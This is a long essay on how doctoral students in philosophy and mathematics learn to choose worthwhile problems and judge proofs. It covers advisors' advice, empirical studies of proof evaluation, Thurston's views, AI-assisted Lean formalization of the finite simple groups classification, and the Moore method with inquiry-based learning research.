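Philosophy students usually find their own topic, and the advisor helps them narrow it. In *Approaching the Dissertation*, Millgram describes his preferred role as a filter. Students bring him ideas, arguments and drafts, and he tells them which look promising and raises objections. He suggests that they ask themselves every weekend whether they have made up a new argument that week, and he expects them to discard many of these arguments. If he supplied the direction himself, he could describe only handholding in his letter of recommendation, and such a letter wouldn't get anyone a job.

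Philosophy probably differs from mathematics here partly because a philosophy student can understand many open questions on arrival, whereas a mathematics student may need two years of study to understand one. But a philosophy student's choice can also depend on the advisor. In Leiter Reports' *Choosing a Dissertation Supervisor*, a discussion among philosophers, Christopher Gauker advises students to write on a topic only if they can find an advisor who knows a lot about it. Kenny Easwaran recalls changing his main area somewhat because he found his advisor so engaging.

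The job market narrows the choice further. *Two Factors in Choosing a Dissertation Topic* (2019), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the hypothetical example of a student who likes both Russian philosophy and the period from Descartes to Kant. It advises her to choose Descartes to Kant, even if a specialist in Russian philosophy urges otherwise, because almost no department advertises for specialists in Russian philosophy. Like Misfeldt and Johansen's mathematicians, she would be choosing by what colleagues value, but her choice would also affect her chances of getting a job.

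Students' first ideas for a topic are usually far too broad. In *Rules for Writing 3*, Peter Adamson, a historian of philosophy in Munich and London, gives the example of "the problem of free will from Aristotle to medieval scholasticism". He often tells students that they can cover about 20% of what they planned, and that their first task is to find the right 20%. They also need a question about that narrower topic. Adamson's first rule, reported in Daily Nous' *Adamson's "Rules" for Writing Philosophy* (2026), is to look for a question whose answer is neither out of reach nor obvious. He recommends that students start from whatever confuses them as they read.

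In *On Writing an MSc Dissertation*, a guide for master's students at the London School of Economics, Roberts asks students to move from a question to a claim of one or two sentences. One of his examples concerns supertasks, which are tasks with infinitely many steps that finish in a finite time. A student with a general interest in infinity and computers might read about a machine that takes half a minute over its first step, a quarter of a minute over its second, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within a minute.

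Alan Turing proved that no ordinary computer can work out, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. The accelerating machine apparently could. It would run the program and raise a flag if the program stopped, and someone could check for the flag after a minute. The student can now ask whether this story makes sense.

One objection is that if the machine switched a lamp on and off at alternate steps, the description wouldn't determine whether the lamp was on at the end. But the flag goes up at most once, so this objection doesn't obviously apply to it, and the student needs a better one. The dissertation that Roberts cites claims that using a physical supertask to compute what Turing's machines can't leads to "serious conceptual confusion, if not outright inconsistency". Unlike an interest in infinity, this is a claim that a critic can attack, by defending the flag.

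A precise claim may still not be worth defending. In *Dissertation Proposal Guidelines*, Millgram (2018) asks for about 15 pages on the problem, the claim, the strategy for arguing for it, and why any of this is philosophically interesting. He refuses to approve a proposal that leaves out the last part. In *Higher Order Truths about Chmess*, Dennett (2007) warns graduate students that people can make philosophy out of almost anything. His example is chmess, a variant of chess he made up, in which the king moves two squares. People could endlessly prove theorems about it and correct one another without learning anything that matters.

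Dennett suggests testing a problem by explaining it to someone outside philosophy and by teaching it to bright undergraduates, and Roberts passes this advice on to his students. If neither audience sees the point after a serious effort, the topic may be a fad. The tests help identify puzzles that interest only specialists, but not fads that are fun to teach. They may also wrongly rule out hard problems, and Roberts concedes that good philosophy is sometimes very complex.

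### Is taste learned by imitation?

Some students take their standards from people they admire. One mathematician whom Misfeldt and Johansen interviewed still repeated his advisor's rule about other people's interests. Tao says he came to understand how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers, and he reproduces a page he annotated in frustration when he was young. Bourgain wasn't his advisor, so people can evidently learn a way of thinking from someone's writing as well as from personal contact.

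Students who share their advisor's taste in problems, however, may have had it before they chose the advisor. In Golde and Dore's survey, 65.2% of students gave matching intellectual interests as a major reason for choosing their advisor. Those students would tend to like the same problems as their advisor even if they had learned nothing about choosing problems.

Imitation also doesn't explain why people keep improving after they leave. One of the Danish mathematicians said he could judge whether he had a chance with a problem much faster than he could 20 years earlier. Misfeldt and Johansen report that their interviewees acquired this skill relatively late, after their education had ended. If so, people probably learn much of it by choosing their own problems and seeing how they turn out, and a doctorate can only begin the process.

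Copying can also go wrong. Dennett recalls in *Writing Content and Consciousness* that many of his fellow graduate students at Oxford in the 1960s followed fashionable philosophy with a disturbing lack of curiosity. And protégés in science seem to do best when they depart from their mentors.

To tell a student's own judgment from preferences borrowed from the advisor, you have to look at cases where the two disagree. Suppose each of them privately predicts which of 20 problems will prove worthwhile, and mathematicians with no connection to either assess the results ten years later. The problems they agreed on would be no evidence of whether the student had gone beyond the advisor. If they disagreed about six and the student was right about four, that would be weak evidence, since someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about a third of the time. Most students work on only a few problems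 during a doctorate, so you can't conclude much from one student's record. The assessors might also share the advisor's prejudices, which is a reason to include some from other fields.

Advisors have to rely on less formal signs. One encouraging sign is that a student drops a problem the advisor likes, for a reason that the advisor hadn't thought of and that stands up to questioning. Another is that a student can explain why a problem from a rival school is good without wanting to work on it.

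There is very little direct evidence on how students acquire this judgment. Misfeldt and Johansen interviewed no students, and the philosophers' advice comes from personal experience. Golde and Dore asked students about their own choices, and 41.8% said they would or might pick a different dissertation topic if they could start again. But that figure covers all 11 subjects, and fewer than half of the students they approached replied. The figure is also hard to interpret, since students may regret a topic because they chose badly or because they have since learned to choose better.

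## How do students learn what counts as a proof?

Mathematicians agree on whether an argument proves its conclusion much more often than they agree on which problems are worth solving. Students can still find the standard of proof hard to learn, because published proofs leave out many steps. A student has to learn which steps a mathematician may skip and which need an argument, without a written rule for telling them apart.

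### Formal proofs and published proofs

In a formal proof, every line either is an axiom, an assumption fixed at the start, or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. People write such proofs in languages such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Published proofs are much looser. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) discusses the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane's view that a proof is in practice a sketch, with enough detail to make translating it into a formal proof routine.

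A gap is a step that a proof leaves out, and it is acceptable when expert readers can fill it in. Mathematicians often leave gaps on purpose. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee journal papers and found that refereeing limits the number of certain deliberate gaps. A referee who can't see why a step holds can ask for a reason, even though the author may think it is obvious.

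Take the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, for a positive whole number n, then n is a multiple of 3 too. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, showed mathematicians several attempts to prove it. Tidied up, one of them goes like this:

> Suppose n is not a multiple of 3. Then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. In the first case n² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1, and in the second n² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Either way, n² is not a multiple of 3.

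This proof has several gaps. It doesn't explain why n must have one of those two forms, and it leaves the reader to multiply out the squares. The reader also has to see that proving "if n is not a multiple, n² is not" amounts to proving the theorem. Few people who study mathematics at university would need help with any of that. Another attempt is shorter:

> Since n² is a multiple of 3, n × n = 3x for some whole number x. So n is a multiple of 3.

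The shorter proof skips a step at the word "so". If the same reasoning worked for 4, then 6 would be a multiple of 4, because 6 × 6 = 4 × 9. The writer hasn't said that the argument relies on 3 being prime, and that a prime that divides a product of two whole numbers must divide at least one of them. The longer proof doesn't skip any steps. Adapting it to 4 fails at n = 4k + 2, because n² is a multiple of 4 although n is not.

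Lean's main library of mathematics already contains the fact about primes, so a formal version of the shorter proof can be a single line that cites it. The shorter proof lacks only that citation, and whether a reader should insist on it depends on what the writer was entitled to assume.

### How far do mathematicians agree?

Weber studied eight research-active mathematicians at a regional university in the southern United States. He gave them up to eight arguments in number theory, a field none of them did research in, and asked them to think aloud while deciding whether each was valid. Seven accepted the longer proof above in its original wording, and one rejected it for its awkward opening lines.

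Of the eight, two called the shorter proof valid, five called it invalid, and one said it depended on what the student already knew. All eight saw that the fact about primes would fill the gap, but they were unsure whether a student on an introductory course could use it without saying so. One reasoned that the students couldn't have met the fact yet, because the exercise would be silly if they had. Another would have accepted the proof from Weber but wasn't sure about accepting it from a student.

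On the other six arguments, everyone who reached a verdict agreed. Weber contrasts this with an earlier study in which eight undergraduates judged four of the same arguments, including the two above, and at first did no better than chance. People evidently learn to judge proofs sometime between an undergraduate course and a research career, but comparing two groups of eight can't show when or how.

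The mathematicians checked proofs less mechanically than a computer would. Seven of them looked first at the overall structure, such as what the writer had assumed, and then went through the lines. Together they assessed 225 statements. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20, could not settle 6, and hesitated over the other 77 before finding a reason to accept them. They constructed what amounted to a small proof in only 15 of those 77 cases, accepted an informal reason in 33, and relied on examples in 19.

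One mathematician made good use of an example when he didn't understand a formula for adding up the divisors of a number. He tried 8, pairing 1 with 8 and 2 with 4, got the right total, and saw how the pairing works in general. In two other cases, a single example persuaded someone of a general claim, though no mathematician would accept that in print. The participants said they could tell from their understanding of number theory when examples were a safe guide, so a student who copied the habit without that understanding would go wrong.

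Six of the eight also said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Some would put more work into an odd-looking step from a colleague because they would assume it was probably right. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes a more direct test, in which researchers varied the supposed author of six arguments and interviewed nine mathematicians about them. The mathematicians' evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. Considering the author may be a sensible way for a busy reader to save time, but it means beginners have to justify steps their advisors could leave out.

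A larger study found more disagreement. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, as you would expect if they thought they had found a definite flaw and the others had merely failed to find one.

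Such disagreement depends a great deal on which arguments mathematicians are asked to judge. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a study by Weber and Czocher in which nearly 100 mathematicians judged five arguments online. More than 98% agreed about three of them, accepting two ordinary textbook proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples. They were divided over the other two, with 62% accepting a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepting a purely visual one.

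To explain why mathematicians can disagree about what counts as a proof, Weber (2015) compares the concept to that of a mother. People have no trouble with the word "mother" until they meet a case, such as an adoptive mother, that has only some of the usual features. A typical proof is convincing, a human can follow it, a reader can fill in its gaps, and other mathematicians have approved it. A computer-assisted proof may convince people even though nobody can follow every step, so mathematicians who agree about ordinary proofs can disagree about that one.

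Mathematicians therefore disagree mostly about unusual kinds of proof and about how much a writer must spell out, which depends partly on the reader's field. None of these studies found them disputing whether a theorem was true. The studies probably exaggerate how much disagreement lasts, because participants could not question the author. Normally, a mathematician who doubts a step asks about it, and the author either supplies the reason or discovers a mistake. But the studies used elementary arguments that people could read in minutes, so they provide little evidence about research papers. Christian Greiffenhagen, who drew on 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals, points out that checking a proof is surprisingly difficult and that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes.

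Judgments of quality are harder to predict. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess the beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness of one proof and found widespread disagreement. But in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) found extremely close agreement when 38 mathematicians compared how well several proofs of the same statement explained it. Perhaps mathematicians agree more easily about explanation than about beauty. It may also be easier to compare two proofs than to assess one in isolation. If so, an advisor would teach a student more by giving them two proofs of the same theorem than by praising a single proof.

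### Thurston on what mathematicians know

Weber's mathematicians couldn't judge the shorter proof without knowing what its readers already accepted. The geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that something similar is true of research. The organisers of Harvard CMSA's September summit on doctoral training included the essay in their list of resources.

Thurston recalls that when he started graduate school at Berkeley he didn't really understand what a proof was. He learned by going to seminars, reading papers and talking to other graduate students. He noticed which facts people quoted without proof, and at first he suspected that some of them had never been established. But when he asked, people could explain the proof or send him to somebody who could. Some of these facts had no written source. People in the field also knew that some published theorems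 were false and that some published proofs were incomplete, so a student who learned only from the library would have been misled.

He concluded that mathematical knowledge is held mainly in the minds of people working on a topic and in the "social fabric" of their community, and that documents support it. One specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, but the same proof takes an hour as a talk and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. People talking in private can draw, gesture and stop at whatever the listener finds difficult, whereas a writer has to turn the idea into symbols that the reader must turn back into an idea.

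Thurston argues that proofs are reliable mostly because mathematicians think critically about the ideas, and much less because they check the formal details, which people do badly. His example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas well before anyone could check the details. But the example also supports checking, which uncovered a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to get round, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The experts were right about the theorem and most of the strategy, but the proof they first believed was incomplete.

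Thurston's essay also defended his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics in an earlier article and used Thurston's geometrization theorem, about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* says the proof was never fully published, while Thurston says that he and others had documented it well enough for people to rely on it. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praise his essay but complain that it distracts from honestly labelling what has been proved and getting proofs into the written record.

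Thurston's own career gives them some support, since it shows that knowledge held by a community can disappear when the community does. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. His papers relied on background that only some readers shared. Within a few years people were warning students off the subject, partly because they thought he would solve everything, and by 1994 he believed that few people understood it as well as specialists once had.

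For his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he instead sent notes to about 1,200 people and published fewer finished proofs. Readers found the notes inspiring but reported that their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to prepare analysts to follow them, and for other parts it was the reverse. Which gaps were acceptable therefore depended on the audience.

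### How advisors pass the standard on

Thurston learned what counts as a proof from seminars, papers and fellow students, but an advisor can speed this up. When a student explains an argument at the blackboard, the advisor questions some steps and lets others pass, and the student gradually learns to predict which steps will be questioned.

Suppose a student presents the shorter proof about multiples of 3, and the advisor asks why n has to be a multiple of 3. The student replies that the 3 must come from one of the two n's. The advisor asks whether the same would be true of a 4. The student tries a few numbers, reaches 6 and sees that the argument needs 3 to be prime. Supplying the missing theorem would have repaired only this proof, but the question about 4 also gives the student a way to test other proofs, by changing an assumption and checking whether the argument still goes through.

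*Curious care* (2023), a study of video-recorded meetings between doctoral students and their advisors at several Australian universities, argues that an advisor's curiosity can show students how a scholar approaches a subject and help them trust their own judgment. The study isn't specific to mathematics, and it describes conversations without measuring what students learned. But it suggests why an advisor's tone in asking "why?" matters, since a student who hears every question as an accusation will learn to hide doubtful steps.

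Students learn another part of the standard by revising drafts. *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians* (Andersen, Johansen and Kragh Sørensen, 2021) follows a talented doctoral student, Adam, and his experienced advisor, Thomas, through successive versions of a joint paper. Adam knew the subject well and could present it clearly, but he had never written a research paper for mathematicians. His first draft was very detailed, and they revised it over two years. A student's proof can therefore have too much detail as well as too many gaps, because justifying every line can hide the one step that experts would want to examine.

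Andersen and colleagues found that the proofs in the finished paper were written for two kinds of checking, and that readers could switch easily between them. Weber's mathematicians, who looked at the structure before the individual lines, would presumably have found that useful. The case involves only one student and one advisor, and both knew how the paper had turned out. Still, the drafts are better evidence than memories alone, because the researchers could ask about particular changes.

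Seminar talks let a student try an argument on people who don't share the advisor's habits. Pure and applied mathematicians may accept different arguments, and an advisor who has discussed a proof for months may no longer notice what it leaves out. The benefit depends on people interrupting. Thurston thought that mathematical audiences were often bad at asking the question on most people's minds, and that many listeners at a general departmental talk were lost within five minutes but sat quietly to the end. A student can therefore learn almost nothing from silence after a talk. Students taught by the Moore method, who prove all the theorems themselves, practice defending proofs much earlier.

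### What computer checking changes

In 1994 Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the present, though he expected computer programs to help people write them before long. A student can now put an argument into Lean, often with an AI model doing most of the translation, and check, without relying on anyone's opinion, whether each step follows.

The biggest test so far concerned the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese report on the project, mathematicians announced in 1983 that the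 proof was finished, but it still had a gap, which they filled in 2004 with another 1,221 pages.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its staff, directing dozens of AI agents, had turned the whole proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most errors the team found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and assumptions an author had forgotten to state. But in 34 places the team had to depart from the published record in a way they considered noteworthy.

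The most serious case was the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification needs to show that its list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that a 1986 proof depended on an assertion that has counterexamples. Huxiu identifies one as the group PSL₂(49). The theorem itself is true, and Axiom's team supplied a new proof after working with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification.

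This gives some support to both Thurston and his critics. The list of simple groups was correct, so the specialists' confidence was justified. Mac Lane thought that translating a good proof should be routine. By that standard, the proofs fell short in a noteworthy way about once every 440 pages, which is impressive for work that people checked by hand. But an important proof relied on a false statement for 40 years. Agreement among experts is good evidence that a theorem is true but weaker evidence that its printed proof works. The figure of 34 depends on what Axiom counted as noteworthy, and other fields may have done better or worse.

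Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, has verified every logical step. This check can establish whether the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, but not whether the definitions are the ones people meant.

The theorem about multiples of 3 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose somebody defines "3 divides n" to mean that n is 3 times some number, but forgets to exclude fractions. Then 3 divides every number, including 4, which is 3 × 4/3. This makes the statement "if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n" trivially true. Lean will accept a proof of it, but the proof won't establish the intended theorem about whole numbers. A person can catch the mistake by trying the definition on 4, but only if they think to do so.

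Research definitions are harder to test. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes another effort to put parts of the classification into Lean, compares two theorems. The first is the Feit–Thompson theorem, that every finite group with an odd number of elements is of a type called solvable. To check its formal statement, a reader needs only a few notions that Lean's main library already defines. The second, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, names three families of groups. The project had to construct two of them itself, so a reader must also check that these constructions produce the right groups.

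Human readers also miss bad definitions. In September, a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described receiving a counterexample to a minor result in one of his papers from a critic he suspected of using AI. The critic was right, although the main theorem of that section survived. But neither the critic nor the journal's referee had noticed a more basic error in how the paper described a key definition, which all the later statements relied on. The mathematician thought that anyone who understood the basic material should ideally have noticed that error first.

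The mathematicians at Harvard's October summit recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that experts in each subject guide the construction of reusable libraries. Less than two weeks later, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced one such library, a Lean version of the 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong started in 2005. If experts have already vetted the definitions in a shared library, a student who uses them has fewer chances to prove the wrong theorem.

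Harvard CMSA's report on the summit also says that authors remain responsible for their claims even when a proof has been checked formally or by AI. It says that a paper's authors should collectively understand it in detail unless the paper specifies who did what. It also recommends giving credit to people who turn a checked AI proof of a significant result into mathematics that others can read. This is sound advice for departments that want students to keep learning from proofs, because a student can now have a correct proof without knowing why it works.

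Advisors may spend less time looking for false steps and more time asking whether a definition is right or which step matters most to the argument. Students will still need to practice the skill that Adam spent two years learning. His first draft was too detailed for mathematicians to read comfortably, and a formal proof is far more detailed.

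## Does proving everything without lectures or books train mathematicians?

R. L. Moore's students had to defend their own proofs in front of critics from the second day of class, which most mathematics students don't have to do until well into graduate school. Moore was a topologist, so he studied properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. He taught at the University of Texas from 1920 until 1969, when he was 86. In the Moore method, students prove all the theorems themselves, without textbooks, lectures or help from one another. Fifty people earned doctorates under him and several became leaders of American mathematics, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the method.

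### How the course worked

Moore began by choosing his students. *Robert Lee Moore, 1882-1974* (Wilder, 1976), an obituary by one of his first students, explains that Moore taught five courses, running from calculus up to research, and took promising calculus students through the sequence to the doctorate. Others were planning careers in chemistry or medicine when they signed up for an advanced course, and stayed. Moore preferred people who didn't know the subject. He might discourage anyone who had already learned the basic facts from entering his first topology course, and he all but forbade students in it to take related courses from his colleagues.

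The mathematician Paul Halmos, who later taught by a version of the method, describes what came next (*Paul Halmos describes the Moore method*). At the first meeting, Moore defined the basic terms, perhaps stated a theorem or two without proof, and dismissed the class. At the next meeting, he asked one student after another to prove Theorem 1. If nobody could, he tried Theorem 2, and if nobody could prove anything, he sent them home to think.

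Once Moore knew how the students ranked, he called on the weakest first. This stopped the best student from turning the course into a series of lectures, and it made everyone else anxious to get off the bottom of the ranking. The rest of the class had to catch any mistake and, if they could, correct it. A student who got stuck gave way to another. Moore sometimes offered a hint, but according to *The Greatest Math Teacher Ever, Part 2* (Devlin, 1999), he never gave away any part of the answer.

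Between classes, students could not read about the subject, discuss it with each other or ask another professor. Many left the room when a classmate was about to prove a theorem they were still working on. Halmos repeats a story, possibly embellished, about a student who glimpsed a figure on the blackboard of an empty classroom, saw from it how to prove a theorem, and angrily disqualified himself from presenting the proof. Moore enforced the rules too. Anna Mullikin, his third doctoral student, recalled that he expelled the other two students in her class of three, one of them a nun who had tried to get help from her.

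Moore did allow some use of books. According to a 2005 biography by J. Parker, quoted on a University of Texas page about Moore, he used calculus textbooks as a source of problems and let doctoral students consult the literature, mainly to make sure that their theses were original.

### A sequence of theorems

The main stumbling block in the first topology course was Theorem 15, that every connected open set is arcwise connected. A simplified version, for sets of points in the plane, shows how a class might prove it.

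The teacher starts with three definitions. A set is open if you can draw a circle around each of its points whose whole inside belongs to the set. An open set is connected if you can't divide it into two open sets that share no points and each contain at least one. An arc is an unbroken curve between two different points that never meets itself. The students then have to prove the following:

1. For any two points inside a circle, some arc inside the circle joins them.
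2. If one arc in a set joins p to q, and another joins q to a third point r, then some arc in the set joins p to r.
3. Take a point p in an open set. The points you can reach from p along arcs in the set, together with p itself, form an open set. So do the points you can't reach, if there are any.
4. In a connected open set, some arc joins any two points.

The first is easy because a straight line will do. For the second, the student at the board will probably say that you follow one arc to q and then the other to r. A classmate should object that the arcs may cross before then, so the combined curve may meet itself. The student can fix this by switching to the second arc at the first point where the two meet, but a sharper critic will ask why such a first point must exist.

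The third holds because every point of the set has a small circle around it that stays inside the set. If you can reach the point from p, you can go on to everything else in the circle. If you can't, you can't reach anything else in the circle either, because you could go on from there to the point. The fourth follows because, if some points were out of reach, the reachable and unreachable points would divide the set into two open sets, which is impossible for a connected set.

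Moore's own version was harder. His undefined terms were "point" and "region", so his students had no straight lines and had to construct the arc, in effect from chains of smaller and smaller regions. Wilder recalls that anyone who managed it was more or less admitted to doctoral work. At universities where Moore's former students taught, a candidate needed no recommendation beyond "He proved Theorem 15".

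A good sequence gives students much of the guidance that a lecture would. The teacher has chosen useful definitions, knows that the theorems are true, and has divided a hard one into steps that a beginner might manage. Students practise finding and criticising proofs, but they get little practice in choosing problems until they reach the research course.

### Where the method came from

Zitarelli argues in *The Genesis of the Moore Method* that Moore developed the method at the University of Pennsylvania between 1911 and 1920, although people usually associate it with Texas. Its roots go back to his boyhood, when he taught himself calculus by reading each theorem, covering the proof and trying to find his own. As a young teacher at Princeton, he disliked the common exams, which made every class move at the same speed. At Pennsylvania he could go as slowly as his students needed, and he started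 a course on the foundations of mathematics in 1912 and one on sets of points in 1913.

Moore's first doctoral student, J. R. Kline, finished in 1916. That year Kline became co-author of a paper that Edward Huntington, a well-known Harvard specialist in axioms, had been presenting alone since 1912. Moore had pointed out that Huntington's system needed two more axioms, and Kline supplied the theorems and examples that involved them. The second student, George Hallett, left mathematics for a career in government reform. More than 50 years later, he credited Moore's training for much of his ability to notice contradictions within a bill. This is only one man's recollection, but it concerns a skill he used outside topology.

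### What the record can show

Three of the 50 became presidents of the American Mathematical Society and five of the Mathematical Association of America, which concentrates on college teaching. Wilder and R H Bing held both offices, so six people held the eight presidencies. Counts of Moore's academic descendants (his students, their students and so on) vary a lot. Wilder estimated over 550 in 1976. Parker's biography put the number at 1,678 in 2005, but Sorensen (2004), in *The R.L. Moore Papers*, had already reported more than 2,600, presumably from different records. All these counts also reflect the growth of American universities, which hired Moore's students and gave them students of their own.

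Devlin offers a more useful comparison. A survey published in 1967 gave the average number of publications by mathematicians who earned doctorates in the 1950s. The highest figures were 6.3 for Tulane University, 5.44 for Harvard and 4.96 for Chicago, while Moore's students averaged 7.1. But this compares one advisor's students with whole departments, and the students of Harvard's best advisor might also have averaged more than 7.1. The comparison also doesn't measure the quality of the papers.

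The larger problem is that Moore picked the students. Wilder argued instead that Moore had proved creative ability in mathematics to be much less rare than people think, since he found it in ordinary calculus classes. But Moore's Texas students together earned about one doctorate a year, and a large university's calculus classes might well contain one exceptional student a year who would have flourished under any attentive teacher. The record also leaves out everyone who tried the method and gave up.

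William Mahavier, who finished his doctorate under Moore in 1957, said that Moore treated each student differently and was a master at saying the right thing at the right time, without spoiling the student's satisfaction in solving the problem. He thought most teachers would not consider giving their classes so much time, which was probably why so many had tried the method without success. If Mahavier is right, the bans on reading and collaboration may have mattered less to Moore's students than having an expert watch them think for several years. Moore had also formed a whole school of mathematicians, so his students had a network of former students ready to hire them.

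To isolate the effect of his method, Moore would have had to assign half of a group of promising students at random to an ordinary course and give them just as much of his attention. Nobody did anything like this. Statistical studies of other advisors have better data but the same selection effect. The best evidence from Moore's case is that few of his imitators took the method as far as he did, and those who tried had less success, which suggests that the rules alone were not enough.

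### What it cost

A class that proves everything covers very little material. Devlin, who admires the method, concedes that it probably won't work for a course that surveys a broad area, and that a teacher would have to modify it for subjects that require a lot of background. Point-set topology, Moore's field, suited it unusually well because a beginner can go from a few axioms to a serious theorem. In algebraic geometry, a student can't rediscover everything in the Stacks Project before starting a thesis.

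Students who don't read also risk proving results that others have already proved. Moore himself published at least one paper that duplicated earlier results. Mullikin's main theorem overlapped with work by Zygmunt Janiszewski, but Janiszewski had published in Polish, according to the University of Texas list of Moore's doctoral students, so the reading ban was hardly the cause. Mathematicians who read widely also duplicate results, but they are more likely to find out in time.

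Halmos was harsher. He thought that Moore cared little about the architecture and elegance of mathematics, that most of his students inherited this failing, and that only the greatest, such as Wilder and Bing, overcame the "handicap" of having studied with him. A student who sees mathematics only as a series of challenges from one teacher may become very good at one kind of problem without ever learning why anyone else cares about it.

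Moore also refused to admit Black students to his courses, and he remained a segregationist long after the University of Texas desegregated. Raymond Johnson, a Black mathematician who studied there, remembers him as the man who came to a topology lecture by a student of Bing's and walked out when he discovered that the speaker was Black. Sorensen writes that Moore gradually overcame a reluctance to supervise women and Jewish students. The method doesn't require this prejudice, but it gave great power to a teacher who chose his students personally and whose recommendation could get them jobs. Moore's refusal denied Black students at Texas the chance of both his training and his recommendation.

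### The defence

Moore answered complaints about coverage by asking a prospective student, "What does information amount to compared to power?" On this view, a mathematician who can prove things can always look up the facts later. This is persuasive up to a point, but the facts include which problems are open and which methods have failed, and people who have never learned to read other people's work may find it hard to start reading it later.

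Halmos criticized Moore but called his method "the best way to teach there is". He doubted that anyone can learn mathematics just by reading, and thought the best way to read a book was to keep the pencil busy and throw the book away. He warned that the method takes more work than lecturing. Preparing a course took him a couple of months, because he had to cut the material into pieces that students could manage, and during the course he had to be able to prove everything himself.

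Mahavier conceded more in his defence. He didn't think it mattered how much the teacher lectured, if at all, as long as students had challenging problems and the teacher talked with them often enough to know what they understood. He expected progress to be very slow at first, and counted material as covered only when students could apply it in new situations. This is a sensible account of teaching, but it has little to do with banning lectures, and a good advisor who meets a student every week could say the same.

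### Evidence from undergraduate courses

Some of Moore's former students, with support from the Educational Advancement Foundation, set out to spread his style of teaching. Their movement grew into inquiry-based learning, a milder form of the Moore method that usually allows collaboration. Students still work through a sequence of problems and present their solutions, but they often work in small groups, and instructors may give short lectures.

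Laursen, Hassi and colleagues (2014), in *Benefits for Women and Men of Inquiry-Based Learning in College Mathematics*, compared inquiry-based courses with ordinary ones at four American universities. They gathered data from more than 100 classes between 2008 and 2010 and observed 42 of them. In the inquiry-based classes, students spent 62% of the time on activities such as presenting, discussing and working in groups, and 27% listening to the instructor. In the ordinary classes, they spent 8% of the time on such activities and 87% listening.

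In a survey at the end of the courses, 544 students in inquiry-based classes and 358 in ordinary classes rated how much they had gained. The inquiry-based students reported larger gains in understanding and thinking, by 0.24 standard deviations, so the average inquiry-based student would rate their gains higher than roughly 60% of the others did. The differences were slightly larger for confidence and attitude, and for working with other people. Women in ordinary classes reported smaller gains than men in understanding and confidence, but in inquiry-based classes women and men reported nearly equal gains.

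These were the students' own estimates, and the women's later grades were as good as the men's after either kind of course. Laursen and colleagues concluded that lectures had weakened women's sense of mastery without making them worse at mathematics. Inquiry-based students in general later earned grades at least as good as other students', which is some reassurance about the material they had missed.

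The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody assigned students to courses at random, although the researchers adjusted for measured differences in background and attitudes. The inquiry-based classes they observed averaged 19 students and the ordinary ones 48. With only 11 ordinary classes, the difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to affect how students feel about a course. The Educational Advancement Foundation also paid for the study. *I on the Prize*, a review by Laursen and Rasmussen, who support inquiry teaching, acknowledges that the most cited findings on inquiry-based learning all come from this one project.

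Researchers who measured performance directly found less encouraging results on gender. They studied inquiry-oriented instruction, a similar approach that grew out of research in elementary schools. In *Inquiry and gender inequity in the undergraduate mathematics classroom*, Johnson, Andrews-Larson and colleagues (2020) found that it widened the achievement gap between men and women. In *When Active Learning is Inequitable*, Reinholz, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found performance differences between women and men in 20 inquiry classes but not in a comparison group taught in other ways. The women's level of participation predicted these differences.

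Both sets of findings may be right, since students can gain confidence without learning as much as their classmates, and the courses and instructors also differed. But if students learn by talking, it matters a great deal who gets to talk. Moore at least had a rule that kept quiet students from leaving the board to the confident ones, though being publicly ranked and called on as the weakest may not have helped them.

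Evans and Dietrich (2022), in *Inquiry-based mathematics education*, reject the case for reform altogether. They argue that people can consciously work with only three or four new items at a time, so beginners who must search for a method as well as understand the material soon run out of capacity. Their main evidence is two analyses published by Alfieri and colleagues in 2011. Across 108 studies, learners who had to discover things without guidance or feedback did 0.38 standard deviations worse than those who received explicit teaching. But in a second set of 56 studies, guided discovery did 0.50 standard deviations better than other methods.

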